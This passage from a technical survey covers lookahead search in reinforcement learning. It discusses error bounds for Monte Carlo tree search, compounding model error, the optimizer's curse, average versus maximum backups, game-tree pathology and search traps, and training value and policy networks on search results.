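Apart from this case, only the ranking of the actions matters. An agent prefers a worse action only if the errors of the two actions differ by more than their true values do. In the running example, the estimate for B is 0.3 too high and the estimate for C is 0.4 too low. These errors differ by 0.7, while the true values differ by only 0.2, so the agent ranks B above C. If all three estimates were 0.4 too low, the agent would correctly play C. For the same reason, the one-decision column of the table limits how much worse the action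 chosen by lookahead can be than the best one. At depth 10, this limit is 0.07.

How errors are arranged across neighbouring states also affects how far ahead an agent needs to search. *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration* (2023) considers agents that try to reach a goal by moving towards states with higher estimates. Such an agent can get stuck at a false peak, a state with a higher estimate than any nearby state. A false peak has depth k if the agent has to look more than k steps ahead to find a state with a higher estimate. An agent that plans k steps ahead or fewer stays stuck and fails to reach the goal. If it looks further ahead than the depth of every false peak, its plan leads to a state with a higher estimate. For example, at a false peak of depth 6, increasing the search from two steps to six doesn't help, but searching seven steps ahead lets the agent escape.

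The limit also depends on a complete search. If the search may return an action whose lookahead score is δ below the best score, each decision can add δ to the loss, and the total loss can grow by δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, this added loss can equal the whole tolerance of 0.5, and searching deeper does not reduce it. Greater depth may increase δ, because the same number of simulations must cover a much larger tree. A deeper search also compares a larger number of noisy estimates, so it is more likely to select one that is too high.

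### Depth and simulations in Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search leaves most branches unexplored, so its result contains sampling error as well as leaf error. In *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) derive a bound that separates the two. They had to change UCT to derive it, because they found that Kocsis and Szepesvári's convergence proof is incomplete.

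The problem is the logarithm in UCT's exploration bonus. It suits slot machines with independent payouts, where a large gap between the average payout and the true mean becomes exponentially unlikely as plays accumulate. Inside a tree, the payouts at a node depend on which actions the search chose further down, and those choices depend on earlier results. The original proof relies on an independence condition that fails here. Exponential concentration would be hard to establish, since earlier research showed that even with ordinary slot machines, the regret of a rule with a logarithmic bonus concentrates only at a polynomial rate.

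Shah and colleagues replace the bonus with one proportional to

N(s)^(1/4) / √N(s,a)

The numerator of the bonus is now the fourth root of the node's visit count instead of the square root of its logarithm, so it grows much faster. After 10,000 visits to a node, the numerator is 10 instead of 3.0, and after 100 million visits it is 100 instead of 4.3. The search therefore returns to a neglected action much sooner. In the earlier example, where action C started with an estimate of 0.2 and 50 imaginary visits, UCT with c = 0.5 needed about 68 million rounds to try C. With the new bonus and the same constant, it takes about a thousand. Shah and colleagues note that PUCT's bonus also grows as a power of the visit count, but their proof does not cover PUCT.

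Their version of the search follows every simulation to a fixed depth d and uses the value estimate there. After n simulations, the expected value that the search returns for the root differs from the true optimal value by at most

γ^d ε + O(1/√n)

where O(1/√n) stands for a term that shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √n. The first term is the leaf error, which depends on depth and not on the number of simulations. The second is the sampling error, and its limit halves each time n quadruples. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and d = 10, the leaf term is 0.035. Once the sampling error is well below that, the agent gains little from running more simulations at the same depth. It needs a deeper search or a better estimate.

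This result is hard to use for setting a budget because its hidden constant depends on the depth, and the theorem does not give the constant's value. One of the parameters in the proof has to more than quadruple with each level of the tree. The misleading chain of decisions that Orseau and Munos studied suggests how large the constant may become. For the search to continue along the chain, the new bonus still has to make up a gap of 1/D at every node, so the parent's visit count must be at least the square of the child's visit count, divided by D⁴. The required visits therefore still grow by repeated squaring, which is what made AlphaGo's rule so slow on long chains.

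The theorem also concerns the average value at the root, so it does not directly limit the loss from the action the agent takes. It requires a finite set of actions, bounded rewards and deterministic transitions. Chess and Go meet the last condition, but problems that involve dice or weather do not.

Shah and colleagues also analyse the loop of search and training, but their agent searches from states drawn at random instead of states it meets in play. To fit the new estimate, it divides the state space into small overlapping regions and gives each state the average search result in its region. This works if the optimal value changes smoothly from one state to the next. For states described by k numbers, the method needs on the order of ε^−(4+k) samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reduce the largest expected error to ε. Any method needs at least about ε^−(2+k) samples to guarantee this.

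The two counts depend on k in similar ways, which is why Shah and colleagues call their method nearly optimal. But both counts grow very quickly. Halving the error takes 64 times as many samples with k = 2 and about 16,000 times as many with k = 10. For a state described by 100 numbers, halving the error raises even the lower limit by a factor of 2^102. Smoothness alone therefore cannot explain why learned estimates work in large games, so the networks must rely on some further regularity in the games.

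*On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (Shah, Somani and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to games in which two players alternate and one's gain is the other's loss. It shows that the errors shrink geometrically from round to round if the search improves the estimate at each state it examines, the fitted predictor carries this improvement over to other states, and exploration reaches a representative set of states in a finite expected time. The paper's worked case has deterministic transitions and again needs about ε^−(4+k) samples. In that case, fitting may make the value errors up to four times as large as in the training data, so a round is certain to help only if the search first reduces the error to less than a quarter of its previous size. With γ = 0.9, the leaf error alone then requires a search depth of 14.

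### When the agent also learns its model

When a program such as MuZero searches inside a learned model, each simulated step may differ from what the environment would do, and later steps build on the mistake. Model error therefore accumulates with depth even as the leaf error shrinks, which is a reason to stop the search early.

Let ε_m be the largest error in the model's probabilities for the next state, measured as the greatest difference between the model and the environment in the probability of any set of next states. With ε_m = 0.001, the probabilities for the state one step ahead are off by at most 0.001. After t steps they are off by at most t times as much. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the expected reward at step t is therefore off by at most tε_m R_max. If value estimates lie between 0 and V_max, the expected estimate at depth d is off by at most a further dε_m V_max. The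 discounted sum of these errors is

C(d) = ε_m (R_max Σ_{t=0}^{d−1} tγ^t + dγ^d V_max)

*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) combines this model error with the error of the value estimate, and *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates the result with C written out. Both divide by 1 − γ^d, which fits an agent that carries out a whole plan before making another. For an agent that replans at every step, the earlier derivation gives a largest total loss of

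2(C(d) + γ^d ε)/(1 − γ)

This example uses the same γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, with ε_m = 0.001, rewards of at most 1 and values of at most 5.

| Depth d | Part due to the model | Part due to the estimate | Largest total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 1.80 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1.18 | 1.62 |
| 11 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.34 | 0.24 | 1.58 |
| No limit | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |

The limit on the loss is lowest at a depth of 11 or 12. Beyond that, each extra step adds more error from the model than it removes from the leaf estimates. No depth now guarantees a loss of 0.5 or less, although 14 steps were enough with an exact model. The model error would have to be below about 0.0003 for at least one depth to meet that tolerance.

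Whether an intermediate depth is best depends on V_max. If the only thing known about the values is that they can't exceed R_max/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, the sum simplifies to

C(d) + γ^d ε = (1 − γ^d) × ε_m R_max γ/(1 − γ)² + γ^d ε

This is a weighted average of two errors, the model's term and ε, and the weight shifts steadily from ε to the model's term as the search deepens. The limit is therefore lowest at either the shallowest or the deepest search, depending on which error is smaller. In the example, the model's term is 0.09 and ε is 0.1, so deeper search is slightly better. With twice the model error, the model's term would be 0.18, and one step would be best.

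These are limits on the worst case, and there is less evidence from experiments. *Model-based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested planning depths of 2, 5 and 20 in a learned model, with and without a value estimate at the end of each simulated path. The estimate improved performance at equal depth, but with it, a depth of 5 did about as well as 20. The paper suggests that compounding model error is the reason but doesn't measure that error separately.

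The best depth also depends on how much data the model was estimated from. *POMRL* (2022) studies agents that estimate their model from a fixed number of samples for each state and action, then shorten their planning horizon by using a lower discount factor than the one in their true objective. A planning discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 steps, and one of 0.99 gives 100 steps. With few samples, a shorter horizon can produce a better policy even though it ignores later rewards. The best horizon is longer when the agent gives more weight to correct prior knowledge of the transitions. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) describes the same tradeoff in statistical terms, where a short horizon introduces systematic error, or bias, but makes the plan less sensitive to which samples the agent happened to collect.

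Because both errors vary from state to state, an agent may do better by varying its search depth. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a second predictor to forecast the model's error at each state for each number of simulated steps. Its algorithm averages the value estimates from every depth up to a maximum, giving less weight to depths with a high forecast error. If the forecast error is zero everywhere, all depths count equally and the average depth is half the maximum. As the forecast error grows, the average depth falls towards zero, where the agent relies on its value estimate alone.

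*Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (2019) instead adjusts depth according to the quality of the value estimate. Its agent trains several value predictors and plans to the full depth when they disagree by more than a threshold. It also measures the gap between the estimate and the values that planning produces, because the predictors may still agree on an outdated value after the environment changes. When both the disagreement and the gap are small, the agent plans less, which saves computation.

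The two methods can lead to opposite choices of search depth at a state unlike any in the training data. The value estimate is likely to be poor there, which is a reason for a deeper search, but a model learned from the same data is also likely to be poor there.

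## Why more search can favour wrong estimates

A deeper search compares more leaf estimates, and the highest of them tends to be an overestimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and a predictor independently rates each of them at 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two averages 0.55, because it is 0.6 in three of the four equally likely cases and 0.4 only when both are low. An agent that takes the action with the higher estimate will on average get 0.05 less than estimated.

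*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank options by estimated value and choose the top one. The average overestimate grows slowly with the number of options. If all options have the same true value and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 10 estimates is too high by 0.15 on average, the highest of 100 by 0.25 and the highest of 1,000 by 0.32.

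The effect is weaker when one option is clearly better, because that option usually has the highest estimate anyway. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. The actions in the running example are worth 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, so if their estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the true values would be one standard deviation apart. The agent would then pick the best action 73% of the time and overestimate the value of the action it picks by 0.054 on average. (The original paper's figures, which came from a faulty simulation, would give 0.022.) With half as much error, it would pick the best action 92% of the time, and the average overestimate would fall to about 0.01.

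Errors that all options share do less harm. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error consists of a part common to all options and a part specific to one. Only the specific part can change the ranking, so the overestimate from selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.75, the highest of 100 estimates is too high by 0.125 instead of 0.25, plus or minus the shared error. The overestimate grows when the true values are closer together, because the errors then have more influence on which option is chosen.

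A longer search gives the agent more chances to find a state that its learned predictor overrates. The same applies when a search uses a learned scorer to choose among a language model's reasoning steps.

Discounting weakens the curse. In a full tree with γ = 0.9, three actions per state, no chance events, equal true values and independent leaf errors of 0.1, the highest backed-up value at the root is too high by 0.08 at a depth of one step, 0.17 at five, 0.15 at ten and 0.08 at twenty. With γ = 1, the error keeps growing with depth, reaching 0.43 at ten steps and 0.63 at twenty. In a tree this regular, all root actions are overestimated by about the same amount, so their ranking need not change. The agent is more likely to choose wrongly when one branch has more options or noisier estimates than another.

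### Backing up the maximum or the average

Suppose the agent must choose between L and R. L leads to a state with ten further actions, all worth 0.5. R leads to a state with one action worth 0.6 and another worth 0.2. R is better because the agent can then take the action worth 0.6. The estimates for the twelve final actions are unbiased, with independent errors of 0.1, and the search has visited the actions in each state equally often. The last two columns show what each kind of backup gives on average.

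| Branch | True value | Average backup | Maximum backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Both kinds of backup favour L. Taking the maximum gives L the highest of its ten estimates, which is inflated by chance, while averaging lowers R's value by including a bad action that the agent would never take.

Further search can correct either mistake. The average for R rises above 0.5 once the selection rule has sent more than three quarters of the visits below R to its good action. The maximum improves if the estimates become less noisy. When they come from simulated games, 25 games per action give an error of about 0.1, and about 60 are enough to bring L below 0.6. When the estimates come from a fixed predictor, the error stays until the search looks beyond those actions.

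In *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Coulom (2006) measured both mistakes in 9×9 Go. His program Crazy Stone searched 1,500 positions from self-play games, and he compared the value after a given number of simulations with a reference value after twice as many. The values were scores in points, on a board with 81 intersections.

| Simulations | Average backup: mean error | Maximum backup: mean error | Average: typical error | Maximum: typical error |
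|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 | +37.00 | 6.44 | 41.70 |
| 1,024 | −4.86 | +7.91 | 6.26 | 9.48 |
| 16,384 | −0.57 | +0.01 | 2.34 | 2.45 |
| 262,144 | −0.58 | +0.25 | 1.85 | 1.49 |

The average was more accurate in short searches and the maximum in long ones. A mixture that shifted from the average towards the maximum as simulations accumulated was at least as accurate as both at every search length. But the comparison favours the mixture, because Coulom used it to compute the reference values and tuned it on the same kind of data.

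Feldman and Domshlak (2014), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, explain why averaging rarely overrates a bad action. Each sample is the return from some way of playing on, and none has a higher expected return than the best one, so the expected average cannot exceed the action's true value. With maximum backup, the search must avoid overrating any action in any state that may follow. If an action has two possible outcomes with three actions each, one large error among the six estimates is enough to make the search overrate it. Averaging protects against this only when the samples are real returns, because learned leaf estimates may all be too high.

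The case for backing up the maximum is stronger when the leaf estimates are better. Ramanujan and Selman (2011), in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, compared average and maximum backup in the board game Mancala, where the difference between the players' captured stones is a good hand-coded estimate. With this estimate at the leaves, UCT with maximum backup (and minimum backup at the opponent's turns) matched ordinary UCT after only 500 nodes and beat it by a growing margin after that. Part of the advantage came from finished games, because averaging dilutes their exact results. With random simulations at the leaves, averaging was again better for nodes with few visits.

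A power mean gives values in between. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) proposed it for UCT, with a proof of convergence, and *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) uses it in a search over graphs. A node's value is

(Σ_a (n_a/n) Q_a^p)^(1/p)

where n_a/n is the share of visits that went to action a. With p = 1 this is the average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. For R's two actions, visited equally often and estimated exactly, it gives 0.40 with p = 1, 0.45 with p = 2 and 0.51 with p = 4. The designer has to choose p, and a higher p also gives more weight to overestimates.

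### Games in which deeper search plays worse

In a game for two players, minimax search backs up the maximum at one player's turns and the minimum at the other's, so it favours overestimates and underestimates at alternate levels. Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that this can make deeper search worse. In his model, every position is a forced win for one player, and the evaluation errors at the leaves are independent. Wherever the choice of move matters, m moves are right and n are wrong. As depth increases, the chance of choosing a right move approaches m/(m + n), the same as choosing at random. This holds for all but finitely many pairs m and n, and for almost every pattern of errors.

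The simplest case has two moves per position. If the player to move can win, one move keeps the win and the other gives it away. If not, both moves lose. Suppose the evaluation labels each leaf as won or lost and is wrong 10% of the time. A search one move deep recognizes a lost position only if both of the positions that follow have correct labels, which happens with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The error rate therefore rises from 10% to 19% for lost positions but falls only to 9% for won ones. Repeating the calculation gives the chance that the search picks the winning move, if it breaks ties at random.

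| Search depth | Chance of the winning move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 3 | 83% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 7 | 64% |
| 10 | 53% |

Nau's explanation is that the deeper a search goes, the more often it gives every move the same backed-up value, which leaves no basis for choosing between them. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pathology*, Don Beal independently found in 1980 that backed-up values in a simple model were slightly less trustworthy than the leaf estimates. Neither result contradicts the limit on lookahead loss, because that limit depends on discounting, which these games lack.

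Nau noted that chess and checkers seemed not to have this problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarize a later analysis by Nau and colleagues, which found the problem worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between the values of nearby positions, and an evaluation with few distinct values. In real games, nearby positions usually have similar values. A chess player who is a queen ahead, for example, remains ahead after most moves. When Nau made the values of sibling positions strongly dependent on each other in a simulation, the problem could disappear, as the Chessprogramming wiki also records. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) removed it in a model with real-valued positions by changing only how the evaluation errors behave.

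Another protection is that some branches of a real game end early, which gives the search exact results. Judea Pearl, who analysed the problem in the early 1980s, pointed this out, and Ramanujan and Selman cite him. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) gives an example from competitive Pokémon. In 33 positions near the end of the game, searches with a small budget returned values within the proven range for every network tested, including one whose direct estimates fell outside that range 79% of the time. A one-step search gave much less protection, and its errors correlated with the network's own, with coefficients between 0.40 and 0.86.

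Estimates may also become more accurate later in a game. Nau and colleagues found that one-step search beat five-step search in a modified Mancala that stopped after eight moves. Ramanujan and Selman reproduced this result, but when they made the artificial errors smaller at deeper positions, the advantage of one-step search disappeared. In the unmodified game, the minimax player that searched deeper always played significantly better. Even so, Nau and colleagues did find parts of chess where deeper search led to worse decisions. *Thinking Too Much* studies the same problem for a single agent finding paths on maps from commercial computer games.

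### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search usually averages its estimates, but this may not protect it from the problem. Nguyen and Ramanujan tested UCT on artificial games in which they could set how likely a move was to throw away a win. In every position a player can win, at least one move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate. They sampled the leaf estimates from the distribution of evaluations by the chess program Stockfish.

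Their main experiment covered two critical rates, three numbers of moves per position, two sets of leaf estimates and five exploration constants, with 500 games for each combination. UCT ran for 10 to 100,000 rounds. At a critical rate of 1, more search eventually led to worse decisions in every combination. At 0.9, this happened mostly in games with many moves per position and in searches with a large exploration constant, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

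Nguyen and Ramanujan also proved that the problem can occur with perfect leaf estimates, so selected errors cannot be the only cause. Suppose that each position has two moves and the critical rate is 1. Right after the agent's move, the position is won if the move was good and lost if it was bad. One level further down, all positions are won after the good move and half are won after the bad one. The difference halves with every level, so five levels down, 69% of positions are won after the good move and 66% after the bad one. If UCT explores evenly, most of its visits go to the deepest levels, where the averages for the two moves are almost the same.

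The proof requires an exploration constant of at least √(N³/(2 ln N)) for a search of N nodes. For 100 nodes that is about 330, hundreds of times the usual value, but in the experiments the effect appeared at much lower constants. More exploration made the result worse here, although it is the usual remedy for a search that neglects good moves. The decline is temporary, since UCT still finds the right move given unlimited search, but it may last for the whole search budget.

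The evidence for real games is indirect. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess by using Stockfish to search positions 20 moves deep (counting each player's move separately), and 40–50% of the positions had rates above 0.9. But rates in chess change during a game, and the experiments held them constant. UCT also showed little or no pathology on an older family of artificial games that had caused problems for minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend that users plot decision quality against search effort in their own domain before deploying the method.

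### Search traps

Averaging has a more familiar weakness in chess, where it can miss search traps. In *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010) define a search trap as a move after which the opponent can force a win within a few moves. A full minimax search to depth k + 1 is enough to identify a trap of level k. They looked for traps at four points in each of 200 grandmaster games and 200 partly random games. About 12% of the grandmaster positions after 47 moves, counting both sides' moves, contained a trap of level 5 or lower. Such sudden endings are very unlikely in Go.

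They then gave UCT as many nodes as minimax needed to find the trap. Values ran from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the trap move should have scored −1. The table shows one position for each level.

| Level of trap | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

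UCT ranked the trap below its preferred move each time, but for traps at level 5 and above the difference was 0.01 or less. When Ramanujan and colleagues started the search inside the trap, so every round had to visit it, UCT quickly identified the level-3 trap. At levels 5 and 7, UCT's estimate generally stayed above −0.15 even with ten times the nodes minimax needed, although some runs found the level-7 trap. In the level-5 trap, UCT spent about 70% of its rounds searching deeper than level 5, exploring long continuations of a game it had already lost.

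Averaging is part of the reason more search can favour wrong estimates. If the opponent has 35 replies, of which one wins at once and the others lead to even positions, an average over equal visits gives −0.03 when the true value is −1. The average gets close to −1 only after selection has concentrated almost all visits on the winning reply, and the same has to happen at each of the opponent's later turns.

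### Corrections and their costs

*Shrinking* an estimate moves it towards a typical value, by more if the estimate is less reliable. Suppose the true values of actions are normally distributed around a mean m with standard deviation τ, and an estimate Q has an error with standard deviation σ. The expected true value, given the estimate, is then

m + (Q − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Let m = 0.5 and τ = 0.1. An action X with an estimate of 0.75 and an error of 0.2 shrinks to 0.55, while an action Y with an estimate of 0.65 and an error of 0.05 shrinks only to 0.62, so the agent now prefers Y. If the assumptions are right, the shrunken value of the chosen action is correct on average, however many actions the agent compared. Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of Bayesian adjustment, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026) mentions a 2007 article that applied the same approach to decision trees with several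 levels. The imaginary visits used to initialise a new node have a similar effect.

If all estimates are equally reliable, shrinking them towards one mean leaves their order unchanged. In the tree with branches L and R, shrinking every estimate with m = 0.5 and τ = 0.1 lowers the maximum for L from 0.65 to 0.58 and R from 0.60 to 0.55, so the agent still chooses L. To correct the choice, the agent would need to know that the values below L differ less than those below R. The result also depends on the assumed distribution. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian estimates may be especially sensitive to this assumption after selection, and proposes separate shrinkage factors for each experiment to reduce the problem.

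*Double estimation* uses one set of estimates to choose an action and an independent set to value it. Even if an action was chosen because of a lucky error in the first set, the second set gives an unbiased estimate of its value. For L, this estimate is 0.5 on average instead of 0.65. But each set has only half the data. In the running example, if estimates from half the simulations have an error of 0.1, the agent picks C 73% of the time. With all the simulations in one set, the error would be 0.07 and the agent would pick C 83% of the time.

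Double estimation also tends to undervalue the state, because it sometimes picks an action that isn't the best and values that action correctly. In this example, it gives about 0.57 when the best action is worth 0.6, while the maximum from the pooled data gives about 0.61. It is therefore most useful when many actions have nearly equal values. With learned predictors, it requires a second network, and the two networks may overrate the same states if they are trained on the same data.

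*Penalties for uncertainty* lower each score by a multiple of the estimate's standard error. With a penalty of one standard error, X scores 0.55 and Y scores 0.60, so the agent again picks Y. This method needs no assumption about how true values are distributed, but it needs a reliable measure of uncertainty and gives up good actions whose estimates are uncertain. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) points out that the errors of different backups may be correlated when one model supplies every prediction in a search. It therefore computes an upper limit on the uncertainty instead of treating the errors as independent.

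The penalty belongs in the final choice of action, not in the search. During the search, it would direct visits away from rarely visited actions such as C, whose low estimate only more visits can correct. In the experiments of *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (2024), a cautious final choice significantly improved performance, while the search worked better when it favoured uncertain actions. Planners given the true uncertainty of their value estimates significantly outperformed ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network, but this advantage disappeared when they used learned measures of uncertainty.

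## Training the estimate on the results of search

Shrinking an estimate or penalizing its uncertainty limits the harm an error does in one search, but the error remains in the next search. To remove it, the agent has to train its predictor on what the search found. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls this loop of search and training Expert Iteration. The search is the expert, and the neural network that learns from it is the apprentice. In each round, the apprentice generates a set of states by playing against itself without search. The program runs a search from each state, trains a new apprentice to predict the results, and uses that apprentice in the next round's searches.

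A search takes far longer than a network evaluation, so the program spends most of its time searching, and old results are worth keeping. One version produced 243,000 new search results each round and discarded the previous ones. Another produced 24,300 each round and trained on the latest 243,000, and it did substantially better. But old results come from weaker searches, so one variant of MuZero, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, searches old states again with its current network.

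### Choosing what to predict

The program can record several things about each state, and each makes a different training target.

| Target | Bias | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcome of the game | None, as an estimate of the value of the policy that played | High |
| Value of the root after search | Inherits errors from the leaf estimates | Low |
| Rewards for n steps, then a search value | Inherits a share γⁿ of the search value's error | Grows with n |
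| Action the search chose | Ignores how close the other actions were | High when two actions are nearly equal |
| Share of visits to each action | Includes exploratory visits | Lower |
| Search's value for each action | Inherits leaf errors, and keeps the old estimate for unvisited actions | High for rarely visited actions |

If an agent wins 60% of its games from a position, the outcomes, recorded as ones and zeros, have a standard deviation of 0.49. Positions from the same game also share a single outcome, so Anthony and colleagues kept only one position per game. They found that a value network needs more than 100,000 independent samples to avoid severe overfitting. Playing that many games with search would have been too slow, so they used games that the apprentice played without search. The network therefore learned the value of the apprentice's weaker play. AlphaGo Zero, which had about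 100,000 times as much computation for training, used the outcomes of games played with search.

MuZero's target is a compromise between outcomes and search values. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, give it as

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards the agent received over the next n steps, and v is the root value of the search it ran at the state it reached after those steps. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.1 in v changes the target by 0.059 if n = 5 and by 0.012 if n = 20. Each extra step replaces part of an estimate with a real reward, but it also adds the randomness of one more action and outcome.

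A learned policy needs a different kind of target, such as the chosen action or each action's share of the visits. In the 30-simulation search at the start of the running example, A had 12 visits, B had 3 and C had 15. If the target is the chosen action, the network should give C a probability of 1, and preferring A is as bad a mistake as preferring B. If the target is the visit shares, the network should give A, B and C probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, so preferring A is a smaller mistake than preferring B.

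Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets on 100,000 searched positions from the board game Hex. The network trained on chosen actions failed to predict the search's move 47.0% of the time, and the network trained on visit shares failed 47.7% of the time. But the visit-share network was stronger by 50 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games against the other, presumably because its mistakes were less serious.

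A network trained on visit shares also learns to explore, because the search visits some actions only to check them. *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates* (Soemers, Piette and colleagues, 2019) instead trained policies to maximize the average of the search's action values. Across a variety of board games, these policies explored less than policies trained on visit shares. They were also at least as strong, and significantly stronger in some games.

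This method is slow to raise the probability of an action that starts near zero, however high the action's value, because each update is proportional to the current probability. Soemers and colleagues saw this in Yavalath, where a line of four pieces wins but a line of three loses. Their program first learned to avoid moves that complete a line of three. Some of those moves also complete a line of four, and the program was slow to learn that they win.

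### A training round for an action the search visited

In the earlier example with a prior weight of 50 and c = 0.5, about 200 simulations lowered the mean for B from 0.7 to 0.5. Suppose the program now trains the predictor to reproduce the search's mean for each action exactly, runs another 200 simulations from the new estimates, and keeps repeating these two steps. The estimate for B, whose true value is 0.4, changes as follows.

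| Training round | Estimate before search | Visits to B | Mean after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 38 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 21 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 14 | 0.43 |

The first round removes two thirds of the error. The second search therefore needs fewer visits to reject B and gives A 162 simulations instead of 100. Later corrections are smaller because the search visits B less often, but by then B already ranks below A. None of these searches visits C, so its estimate stays at 0.2.

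If the predictor is a neural network, training it on B also changes its estimates for similar states. The search may then avoid the same mistake in states it has never examined.

### Why the gains compound

Suppose the agent searches every branch five steps deep from every state, and training reproduces the root values exactly. With γ = 0.9, the search multiplies the largest error by 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The next search uses the improved estimates at its leaves, so it multiplies the remaining error by 0.59 again. After four training rounds, 12% of the original error remains, the same as after a single search twenty steps deep.

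With three actions per state, a twenty-step tree has 3.5 billion branches, while four five-step trees have 972 between them. The shorter trees can replace the longer one because each leaf estimate already contains the results of earlier searches. But the agent has to search from a great many states, and the predictor has to generalise from those to states the agent has not searched. In Shah, Xie and Xu's analysis, this generalisation was the reason so many samples were needed.

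Anthony and colleagues tested both halves of the loop in Hex. A search that used the apprentice's policy won 97% of its games against the same search without it, even though evaluating the network halved its speed. Doubling the plain search's simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat experts from earlier in training.

The loop improves faster the more the search outperforms the network and the more closely the next network matches the search. A longer search outperforms the network by more but leaves time for fewer training examples, which can make the next network match the search less closely.

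### When a round improves the policy

A step is a policy improvement if the new policy's value is at least as high as the old one's in every state, and higher in at least one unless the old policy was already optimal. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from *greedification*, which only requires the new policy to choose actions with a higher average Q-value in each state. If the Q-values are exact for the old policy, greedification guarantees improvement, because using the new policy for one step and the old policy afterwards cannot lower the value of any state. The same is true at every later state, so using the new policy throughout cannot lower the value either.

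The guarantee does not hold without exact Q-values. In the running example, a policy that picks A, B and C with equal probability has an average estimate of 0.47 and a true win rate of 50%, assuming the best play afterwards. A greedy policy based on the learned estimates always picks B, which raises the average estimate to 0.70 but lowers the true win rate to 40%.

Search can improve a policy more than a one-step change can. Suppose the agent may change its policy only at a limited set of states, such as those in its search tree. Oren and colleagues show that the best change is the solution of a smaller planning problem, in which the old policy takes over whenever the agent leaves the set. If the agent can't return after leaving, planning can stop at the state where it leaves and use the old policy's value there. Tree search does this when it evaluates a leaf with a value estimate. If the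 agent can return, stopping there may miss the best change, but the result is still at least as good as the best one-step change. These results assume that the model and the values at the boundary are correct.

*Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* treats each training round as a limited step away from the old policy P, because PUCT's visit shares approximately maximize the average Q-value minus a penalty for departing from P. The exact solution gives action a the probability

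λP(s,a) / (α − Q(s,a))

where λ is the weight of the penalty, which shrinks as visits accumulate, and α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the 30 simulations above, with equal values of P and c = 1, λ is 0.17 and the solution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.28, 0.15 and 0.57. The visit shares were 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50. (Those visits came from UCT, which approximates the solution for a different penalty.)

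If the solution stayed fixed during a PUCT search, each action's share of visits, calculated after adding one extra visit to every action, would differ from it by at most (K − 1)/(K + N), where K is the number of actions and N is the number of simulations. This limit is 0.06 for three actions and 30 simulations, but 0.80 for 200 actions and 50 simulations, so visit shares may be a poor training target when the search is short. A version of AlphaZero that used the exact solution reliably outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous control tasks.

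### Guaranteeing improvement with few simulations

A search that skips some root actions can make the policy worse even if its value estimates are exact. Suppose the network gives actions A and B a probability of 0.4 each and C a probability of 0.2, and the policy's average true value is 0.48. If the program has time for only two simulations, it visits A and B once each, so the visit shares are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Training the network to match these shares lowers the average to 0.45, because the policy no longer chooses C, which has a true value of 0.6.

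*Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) introduced Gumbel AlphaZero and Gumbel MuZero to prevent this. At the root, the program adds a random number g(a), drawn from the Gumbel distribution, to the network's logit for each action (its log-probability up to a constant). The action with the highest total is then an exact random sample from the network's policy, and the k actions with the highest totals are a sample of k different actions.

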